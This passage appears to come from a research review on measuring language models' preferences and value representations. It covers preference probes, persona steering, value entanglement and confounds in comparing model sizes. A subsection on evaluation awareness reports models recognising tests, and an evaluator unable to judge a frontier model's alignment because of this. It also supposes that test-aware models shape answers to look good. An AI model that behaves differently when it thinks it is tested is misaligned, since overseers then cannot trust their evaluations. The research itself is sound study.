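Playing the villain also changed how the vector scored the same material. At the end of a reply that carried out the task, benign tasks scored 4.52 points higher than harmful ones on the probe's scale when Gemma played the assistant, but harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher when it played the villain. The text encoder's scores did not reverse, so the wording of the conversation doesn't easily explain the change. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

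The probe's predictions transferred only partly between characters. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the villain's utilities. When the researchers trained a probe on one character and applied it while Gemma played another, excluding the assistant, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the first character's preferences and only 0.43 with those of the character Gemma was playing. Training on four characters instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation for a new character from 0.49 to 0.71.

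Steering transferred much better. The assistant's vector moved the rate at which other characters chose a task from about 5 percent to about 95 percent on average, and it could make the villain choose helpful tasks. Strong steering can override a choice without using the process by which a character normally chooses, so this result doesn't show that the characters evaluate tasks identically. Together, the steering and probe results show that one model can have conflicting rankings and still use some of the same internal features for them.

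### A single axis for "good" and "true"

The preference vector also separated true statements from false ones, although the researchers had trained it only on task choices. True statements scored 1.9 standard deviations higher in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. If the scores follow bell curves, a random true statement would outscore a random false one about 91 percent of the time in Gemma and 82 percent in Qwen. The text encoder did about as well on this test, so the result isn't strong evidence that models evaluate truth and tasks in the same way.

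Lu, Song and Wang studied that overlap in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025). They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported 175 statements on subjects such as abortion, and found the direction along which its activity varied most. That direction accounted for 26 percent of the variation and correlated at 0.89 with the model's answers. Steering along it also changed how positive the model judged news headlines to be.

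The researchers then derived two more directions, one from judgements of whether words are positive and one from judgements of claims such as "a comes before b". When they projected the activity for the words onto the word direction and the original one, the results correlated at 0.96. The same comparison for the letter claims, using the direction derived from them, gave a correlation of 0.995. They conclude that the model uses a single axis, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis, for what is good and what is true.

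The directions were less alike, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.64. Different directions can rank examples in nearly the same order if the examples vary mostly along the part the directions share. The results therefore support a large common component, plus parts specific to each task.

That component seems to track agreement more than truth. In Qwen2.5-3B, which often got the letter questions wrong, positions on the axis separated the model's "right" and "wrong" answers almost perfectly but separated true claims from false ones much less well. Steering could also make a model agree with a falsehood and then defend it. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B wrote that "i" comes before "h" in the alphabet to support the claim that "ice" comes before "house".

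A model can agree that a war took place without favouring the war, and a general tendency to give positive answers could produce much of the overlap. Lu and colleagues used different answer letters for statements and headlines, so the axis doesn't simply promote one letter. Steering also had no significant effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". But neither check shows whether the axis reflects liking something or agreeing with it.

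### Moral judgements that affect grammar and prices

Shared representations can also lead a model to confuse one kind of value with another. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested this with 17 sentences about good and bad deeds, each in four versions with different numbers of grammatical errors. Ratings of grammar and morality were almost unrelated in people (correlation 0.05) but correlated at 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B. When rating grammar from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water projects.

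Bad deeds lowered the models' grammar ratings, but bad grammar didn't lower their moral ratings. Most of the open-weight models showed this effect, and the closed ones did not.

More models, including some closed ones, failed a similar test with prices. Cho and colleagues put an object in the background of each deed, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist, and asked the models for the economic value. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings correlated at 0.73 with morality and only 0.24 with the object's retail price. For GPT-5.4 nano, the figures were 0.46 and 0.60.

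The price results are harder to interpret than the grammar results. The instructions were to rate each sentence, so a model might reasonably have priced the act it described instead of the watch. The study compared the answers with retail prices rather than with people's answers to the same question, so it is unclear whether people would have read the question differently.

To look for a cause inside the models, researchers computed a moral direction by subtracting the average activity for bad deeds from the average for good ones. Reversing the models' activity along that direction moved grammar and price ratings closer to the correct values, which shows that the direction affects both. Removing the direction did not reliably change even the moral ratings. Because reversing a signal is a larger change than removing it, the experiment can't show how much of the models' confusion of moral value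 with grammar and price normally comes from this direction.

These results all concern ratings. A model that mixes up moral and monetary value when rating would probably also mix them up in choices that involve both, but the study did not test choices.

### How steering one value affects others

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, looked for spillover among 20 human values. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle. Neighbours such as two forms of benevolence support each other, and values on opposite sides conflict. With 20 values, each step around the circle is 18 degrees, so the theory predicts this similarity between two values:

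expected similarity = cos(18° × number of steps between them)

Neighbours should have a similarity of 0.95, values five steps apart should be unrelated, and opposites should have a similarity of −1.

The researchers built a steering vector for each value from pairs of answers to the same question, one expressing the value and one neutral. One simple method averages the difference in the model's activity between the two answers across all pairs. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the similarities between vectors made this way had a rank correlation of 0.46 with those the theory predicts. The best method reached 0.51. Other methods search directly for a vector that makes the model pick the desired answer, and their vectors showed no significant match with the circle.

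They next steered towards each value and measured how often the model picked the answer expressing each of the other 19. With the vectors based on differences in activity, this spillover generally decreased with distance around the circle. The rank correlation, where 1 means spillover always fell with distance, ranged from 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama 3.1 8B. With the directly optimised vectors, the correlation was 0.08 to 0.20 in Qwen and negative in Llama.

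Abootorabi and colleagues write that steering raises compatible values and suppresses opposing ones, but their figures show only the order of the effects, because the researchers first subtracted each steered value's average effect and each target value's average gain. Suppose steering towards achievement raises choices that favour power by 8 percentage points and choices that favour equality by 2. Subtracting an average gain of 5 turns these into +3 and −3, although steering raised both.

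The pattern of spillover depended on the method used to build the vector, even when the model and the target value were the same. Some of the directly optimised vectors steered Qwen towards the target value about as well as the other vectors did. Because spillover depends partly on the vector, it isn't a direct measure of how entangled the model's values are.

The training examples may also create some of the sharing. Many of the source arguments express several values at once, so the vectors for neighbouring values can have similar content. When the researchers favoured examples with a single value, the match between the averaged vectors and the circle fell from 0.46 to 0.32 in Qwen. The match for the model's unsteered activity also fell, so the change in examples may account for part of the drop.

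A crude steering vector can cause spillover between values that a model represents separately. Suppose one direction represents caring and another, at right angles to it, represents tradition. If the examples of caring used to build the vector often mention family customs, the averaged vector might consist of 0.8 units of caring and 0.6 of tradition. Adding ten times this vector would add 8 units of caring and 6 of tradition, and the two values would appear entangled because of the examples.

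Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, shows that an averaged vector can fit its own examples poorly. Braun tested 36 kinds of behaviour in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 pairs of examples to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. Steering made the desired answer less likely in about a third of the test cases, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 percent depending on the behaviour.

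The cause appears to be disagreement between the examples. For each pair, Braun calculated the difference in activity between an answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. If these differences point in many directions, they partly cancel out when averaged. The following ratio measures how much:

average length of the individual differences ÷ length of their average

It equals 1 if all the differences point the same way. It was around 2 for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest, which means more than three-quarters of their typical difference cancelled out.

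Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. The similarity between them was as low as 0.07, where 1 means the same direction, yet on average they worked about equally well. So two vectors can steer the same behaviour while changing the rest of the model's activity differently. Braun did not measure effects on other behaviours, so the thesis explains how spillover could arise from a crude vector but not how often it does.

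The same concern applies to the preference vector, though less strongly. Gilg and colleagues fitted it to thousands of utilities instead of averaging pairs of examples, and it predicted preferences on topics that were not in the fitting data. When they refitted it without one of their five task sources, the new vector's similarity to the original ranged from 0.71 to 0.96, so its direction still depends somewhat on which tasks are used.

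### Comparisons across model sizes

No study has isolated the effect of capability on how much preferences overlap inside a model. The closest evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes within one family, because their architecture and training are more alike than those of models from different families. The table shows how closely the averaged vectors in Abootorabi and colleagues' study matched the circle of values in three families of base models.

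| Family | Parameters (billions) | Match with the circle, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12 | 0.13, 0.30, 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7, 14, 32 | 0.24, 0.31, 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8, 2, 4, 9 | 0.25, 0.34, 0.41, 0.46 |

The match improves with every increase in size, which suggests that larger models organise values more like humans do, with compatible values closer together and conflicting ones further apart. Their values aren't necessarily more entangled overall, since a better match requires some pairs of values to become less alike.

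Less noisy vectors could also produce the trend, because random error would hide the same underlying pattern. One of the methods that optimises vectors directly showed no reliable trend with size. The trend also concerns how base models represent answers that express a value, which may differ from what the models prefer. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, which is closer to what people use, had a match of only 0.24, compared with 0.46 for the base version. The researchers measured spillover in just two models of similar size, so they have no evidence on whether it grows with model size.

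The single axis for judgement shows no such growth. Lu and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and compared the direction for supporting statements with the directions for positive words and true claims.

| Qwen2.5 version | Similarity to positive words | Similarity to true claims |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 7B | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 14B | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 32B | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 72B | 0.60 | 0.61 |

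If anything, the overlap with true claims is smaller in the larger models. But that could be simply because larger models have longer lists of numbers, which makes it harder to estimate a direction precisely from a few hundred examples or fewer.

Confusion between kinds of value was also unrelated to model size. Across the models that Cho and colleagues tested, parameter count had a correlation of 0.03 with confusion between morality and grammar and −0.08 with confusion between morality and price. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the correlation between moral and grammar ratings was 0.46 at 7 billion parameters and 0.39 at 72 billion. Models from the same family tended to show similar amounts of confusion, which suggests that training matters more than size.

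Comparing Gemma with Qwen suggests that different characters may share less of their preference representation in larger models. Gilg and colleagues could barely steer Qwen-3.5-122B, even though the probe predicted its utilities better than Gemma's. The largest swing they found at normal strength was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. They also trained a version of Qwen to be sadistic and found almost no transfer between its probe and the default assistant's (correlations of −0.10 and 0.05). They suggest that a smaller model may have to represent different characters' preferences in a common space, while a larger one can keep them separate.

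Other differences between the models could explain both results. Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 10 billion parameters per token, so by that measure it is smaller than Gemma. Steering along a single direction tends to work less well in models of this type, and the test used only ten pairs of tasks. The sadist's character came from further training, whereas Gemma's characters came from prompts. Preferences did transfer to characters that other researchers had trained into Llama 3.1 8B, but they used a different training method, so that comparison doesn't isolate size either.

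A direct test would repeat the same procedure on models of several sizes from one family, with the same architecture and post-training. It would fit utilities to each model's choices, check how reproducible they are, and then measure how well a vector from one set of preferences predicts and steers another. Without the reproducibility check, a stronger result in the larger models could again reflect more consistent choices.

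## What distorts comparisons between weaker and stronger models

More consistent answers can make a model's preferences and internal representations look better organised than they are. Weak and strong models also differ in other ways that affect the measurements. Most of these differences make stronger models' preferences look better ordered than weaker models', though a few have the opposite effect.

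### Noise

Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, and its choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. It picks A over B 60 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time. Each of those probabilities means odds of 1.5 to one. The odds multiply to 2.25, so it picks A over C 69 percent of the time. If a researcher asks about each pair once, the answers can form a cycle in either direction:

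P(cycle) = P(A beats B) · P(B beats C) · P(C beats A) + P(B beats A) · P(C beats B) · P(A beats C)

= 0.6 · 0.6 · 0.31 + 0.4 · 0.4 · 0.69 = 0.22

Multiplying the utilities by 5.4 raises the probabilities for neighbouring outcomes to 90 percent. The ranking and the relative distances between outcomes stay the same, but the cycle rate drops to 2 percent.

| Measure | Neighbours at 60% | Neighbours at 90% |
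|---|---|---|
| A chosen over C | 69% | 99% |
| Cycles, one answer per pair | 22% | 2% |
| Cycles, majority of 21 answers per pair | 5% | Under 0.01% |
| Single answers that the true ranking predicts | 63% | 93% |

Noise therefore makes weaker models' preferences look less orderly, with more cycles and lower predictive accuracy. Asking about each pair more often reduces the problem, but the noisier model still has many more cycles at 21 answers per pair.

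A fairer comparison would equalise the noise. Researchers could shrink the stronger model's fitted utilities until its average preference strength matched the weaker model's, then simulate choices from them. If the weaker model still had more cycles than the simulation, noise around a single ranking would not explain the difference.

Another solution is to read the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven principles such as loyalty and fairness. Each model judged all 21 pairs of principles 12 times, once in each presentation order at each of six levels of severity.

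A set passed the lenient test if a single ranking matched the model's more likely answer on every pair. The strict test also required each of those answers to have a probability of at least 90 percent. GPT-5.2 passed the lenient test on 10 sets and the strict test on 6, while DeepSeek V3.2 passed the lenient test on 9 and the strict test on none. The two models therefore differ much more in how strong their preferences are than in how consistently they rank the options. Random leanings would pass the lenient test on only about 1 set in 400, so the lenient scores are unlikely to be due to chance.

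### Position bias

A model that always picks the first option has no ranking. If the researcher randomises the order of each pair, its choices are random. The three pairwise choices among any three options then have eight equally likely patterns, two of which are cycles, so the cycle rate is 25 percent.

A partial position bias adds cycles to a real ranking. In Wang and colleagues' occupational experiment, this bias averaged 417 Elo points in models without reasoning and 101 in models that always or sometimes reason. In the 90 percent example above, a bias of 101 points would raise the cycle rate from 2.0 to 2.4 percent, and a bias of 417 would raise it to about 10.5 percent. The weaker models in the study mostly ran without reasoning, so position bias tends to strengthen the trend, and the trend did weaken when the researchers left out the most biased models.

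Position bias can also create a false ranking. If a researcher always shows A before B and B before C, a model that picks the first option will appear to rank them perfectly, and reversing the presentation order will reverse that ranking. Something similar happened with Grok 4.1 Fast in one of Wasson and colleagues' sets. Within each presentation order, its answers fit a single ranking, but reversing the order flipped 18 of its 21 preferences.

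Averaging the answers from both orders keeps the direction of the preference but makes it look weaker. With a bias of 417 points, a true preference of 90 percent averages out at 72 percent. Buchanan and Foster avoid this by averaging the logarithms of the odds instead:

corrected log-odds = ½ · (log-odds of A when A is first + log-odds of A when A is second)

If the bias adds a constant to the log-odds of the first option, it cancels exactly.

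Averaging over different questions is riskier. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a single ranking. For three of the four, that ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets, which the researchers call an artefact. It may partly reflect a real general tendency, because each level of severity used different examples, and averaging removes their peculiarities. But a model's average could be orderly even if none of its separate sets were, so researchers should test each set for order before averaging.

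### Whether the model understands the options

A weak model may not understand the options it is choosing between. Mazeika and colleagues' list includes a national carbon tax and a two-point rise in interest rates by the Federal Reserve. A model that doesn't understand these might answer at random, making its choices noisier. It might also react to a familiar word, for example by rejecting any outcome that mentions inflation, and so appear consistent for the wrong reason. Poor comprehension will usually exaggerate the trend, but reactions to familiar words could hide it.

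Asking models to choose rather than produce something removes part of the problem. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) had six models select from 200 story constraints, such as tone or setting, so that writing ability would not affect the result. The models chose constraints on style 1.78 times as often as constraints on events. But a model still has to understand a constraint to have a meaningful preference about it, and the researchers did not design the study to attribute differences to scale or training.

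Researchers could first test comprehension separately, then compare models only on the items that all of them understand. The direct comparisons in Ajayi and colleagues' ladder study come close to such a test. Even Ministral 3B, the smallest model there, picked the better of two versions of an outcome 90.8 percent of the time, so an inability to tell the versions apart probably doesn't explain most of its broken curves. Wasson and colleagues did not check whether their models agreed with people about which principle each example violated or how severe the violation was.

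### Indifference and refusal

A model that is indifferent between two options must still pick one in a forced choice. If it picks at random or by position, its answers average out near fifty-fifty across both orders. But if it breaks ties by content, for example by always taking the option that sounds more generous, it gives the same answer in both orders and seems to have a strong preference. If stronger models break ties this way more often, forced choices will exaggerate how much preferences increase with capability.

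In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B compared 60 pairs of bundles for which the correct response was that neither was better. Neither model ever gave that response, at temperature 0 or 1. Instead, they consistently broke ties with a default rule, comparing the bundles item by item in order of importance. These were reasoning problems rather than questions about the models' own preferences, but the same rule would make an indifferent model look decisive.

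Refusals can distort the results too. In Buchanan and Foster's investment task, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on responses other than the permitted letters. Some of this may be formatting, since a model might start a bolded answer with an asterisk. Researchers usually discard such responses and rescale the rest. If a model mostly refuses when it has no preference, discarding its refusals makes it look more decisive than it is.

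A separate run could offer "no preference" and "decline to answer" as options. A low probability of such answers under the ordinary instructions doesn't show that a model would reject them if they were offered. In Wasson and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash never assigned more than 0.074 percent probability to responses such as "Both" or "Neither", but the prompt required it to answer only with a number.

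### Sampling temperature

Buchanan and Foster show that the standard rule for picking the next token, which uses the temperature setting, is itself a random utility model:

P(option i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ / τ)

The model computes a score u for each possible token, the sum is over all possible tokens, and τ is the temperature. Halving the temperature has the same effect on choices as doubling every score.

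The same temperature can produce very different amounts of noise in two models, because their scores may be on different scales. A one-unit difference in utility between two options changed the gap between their scores by 1.482 in Gemma 4 31B and by only 0.039 in Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 1 and without position bias, Gemma therefore picks a portfolio worth five units more than another (roughly five extra percentage points of return) 99.9 percent of the time, while Llama picks it 55 percent of the time.

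With three portfolios spaced five units apart, single answers from Llama would form a cycle 24 percent of the time, while answers from Gemma almost never would. But when the researchers used the scores directly, which contain no sampling noise, Llama was slightly more transitive than Gemma (0.994 compared with 0.968). On this task, sampling one answer per pair would wrongly make Gemma look more transitive.

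Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but a model that leans 51 percent toward one option will then choose it every time. This is acceptable for studying the order of preferences but not their strength. Some developers don't allow the temperature to be changed. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could run only at a fixed default.

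Reading probabilities directly is the cleanest way to remove noise, but it isn't possible for many of the most capable systems. When a model reasons first, its choice depends on the reasoning it happens to write, so the probability of the first token no longer measures its preference. Wasson and colleagues therefore turned reasoning off. They also had to leave out Claude because Anthropic doesn't release token probabilities.

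### Post-training, reasoning and distillation

Wang and colleagues had no base models, so they couldn't tell which preferences came from pretraining and which from post-training. This matters because post-training can also teach a model to give answers people approve of. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compares models with people in survey experiments, reports that this tendency is particularly strong in instruction-tuned models. If newer models have learned it more thoroughly, they may all rank outcomes from admirable to shameful, which would make their rankings look orderly and similar whatever the models would do in practice.

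One possible control is to match the options for social approval. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine models playing characters with known personalities. On ordinary rating scales, the models' answers shifted strongly towards approved traits. Having the models choose between equally desirable statements greatly reduced the shift while mostly preserving the intended personality. A study of preferences over outcomes could similarly compare two outcomes that people consider equally admirable. Such pairs may be closer in utility, so they would need more answers.

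When only some of the models compared reason before answering, the effect of reasoning can be mistaken for an effect of capability. In Wang and colleagues' question experiment, Grok 4.1 and GPT-OSS 120B, which reason before answering and score 24 on the Artificial Analysis index, had position biases of 45 and 95 Elo points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scores 44 but ran without reasoning, had a bias of 284. Other factors also matter, because Gemini 3 Flash ran without reasoning too and had a bias of only 34. Testing each model both with and without reasoning, as Ajayi and colleagues did for six models, avoids the confusion.

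Distillation distorts comparisons in the opposite direction, because a small model may inherit a larger one's rankings. The two can then look equally consistent even if the small model would not have become consistent on its own. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell what scale contributes. A flat trend across distilled models is therefore weak evidence that scale doesn't matter.

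### Capability scores and the number of models

Once most models score near the maximum on a benchmark such as MMLU, the benchmark can no longer separate the strongest ones. A correlation between MMLU scores and a measure of preferences then depends mostly on differences among weaker models. If preferences keep changing gradually as the strongest models improve, the change will look like a sudden jump when plotted against MMLU, because those models have nearly the same score.

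Another problem with MMLU is that it is multiple-choice, so a model that handles answer letters badly will do poorly on both the exam and the preference test. This could produce a correlation unrelated to values. Measures that don't use multiple choice provide a check on this. In one of them, LMArena, people vote for the better of two freely written answers. The table shows how Wang and colleagues' results on questions correlate with different measures of capability. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and the Epoch index combines many benchmarks.

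| Capability measure | Models | Cycle rate | Preference strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 20 | −0.67 | 0.51 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Index | 20 | −0.64 | 0.55 |
| LMArena | 20 | −0.70 | 0.76 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 16 | −0.79 | 0.78 |
| GPQA Diamond | 15 | −0.82 | 0.84 |

The trend is at least as strong with LMArena as with the main index, so trouble with answer letters on the capability test can't explain it. How strong the trend appears still depends on the measure, although some of the variation comes from the different sets of models.

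Twenty models is also a small sample. If they were independent, a correlation of −0.67 would have a 95 percent interval from about −0.86 to −0.32. But the 20 models come from ten providers, and models from the same provider often share data and training methods. In the extreme case, if each provider's models were near-copies of one another, the effective sample would be ten and the interval would run from about −0.91 to −0.07. Clustering makes a chance result look more certain than it is, though it doesn't push the estimate in a particular direction.

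Dropping one model family at a time shows whether the result depends on a single developer's models. When Wang and colleagues did this for the avoidance of tedious tasks, the correlation with capability was weakest, at 0.49, without the Gemini models. The same check would be useful for cycles.

### Test items written or judged by models

Models often help create the tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders in Ajayi and colleagues' test and GPT-5.5 approved them, so the test may favour strong models, or models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

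In Wang and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B derived the leisure questions from the models' own essays. The models may therefore like these questions partly because they match their own style or favourite subjects.

The same study used each model's own labels to work out which features of a question it preferred. This risks circularity, since a model that avoids a question may also be more likely to label it unpleasant. Agreement between models on the labels averaged 0.57, where 1 is perfect, and was only 0.30 for whether a question was ambiguous. Repeating the analysis with the most common label across all the models gave broadly similar results, with a correlation of 0.64. Items and labels from people, or from models outside the comparison, would be safer.

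### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could tell test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined. At the best layer, a probe scored a random test prompt higher than a random ordinary one more than 70 percent of the time. The paper also describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would not be reliable.

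Evidence on whether evaluation awareness increases with model size is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found a steady increase across models from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families. But *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), which covers 11 models in three families, found no uniform trend. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the internal signal of awareness sometimes weakened as models grew. The signal also didn't reliably match the models' behaviour, so a model may detect a test without changing how it behaves.

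A model's stated preferences could look more orderly if it recognises a test of its values, because it might base every answer on the same idea of what a good assistant should prefer. That would reduce cycles in its preferences and make different models' answers more alike, even if their choices in ordinary use were less consistent.

A model trying to make a good impression would presumably avoid some of the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American. But these valuations appear only when many separate comparisons are combined, so a model could try to look good in each answer and still produce an embarrassing overall pattern.

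Wang and colleagues argue that awareness threatens their study less because most of the choices they give models have no obviously right answer. The argument is convincing for a choice between explaining fungi and fixing a computer, but less so for questions about ethics.

The format of a preference test may also limit how much weak and strong models differ in recognising that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that models with fewer than 14 billion parameters mostly recognise tests by their structure, though the larger ones among them rely more on other cues. A bare choice between "A" and "B" may look like a test to models of every size. Awareness would then distort comparisons more when researchers hide the choice inside a realistic task that only stronger models recognise as a test.

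These studies measured whether models recognise tests but did not test whether this recognition changes the order of their preferences. One could test this directly by using steering to suppress the internal signal of this recognition, repeating the forced choices and checking whether cycles increased more in stronger models. The suppression would have to work equally well at every model size, which may be difficult. In the same 2026 study, steering failed in the smaller models and rewriting the prompt worked less well in the larger ones.

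### Designing a fairer comparison

A study could control most of these problems together:

1. Choose several sizes from one model family, trained on the same data with the same methods, and with no size trained on another's outputs.
2. Test each size before and after post-training, and score both versions by the probabilities of the same answer letters.
3. Run every model without reasoning, then repeat the test with reasoning on wherever it is available.
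4. Use outcomes written by people and keep only those that every model understands.
5. Ask in both orders, correct for position bias, and offer a "no preference" answer in a separate run.
6. Equalise preference strength, then compare the remaining cycles and the accuracy on held-out choices.

If larger models had fewer cycles only before the last step, they would have stronger preferences but not better-ordered ones. If the difference remained in the base models, pretraining at larger scale would be enough to produce it. If it appeared only after post-training, researchers would next give models of one size different amounts of post-training. Since one family offers only a few sizes, they would need to repeat the comparison in several families before treating the result as general.
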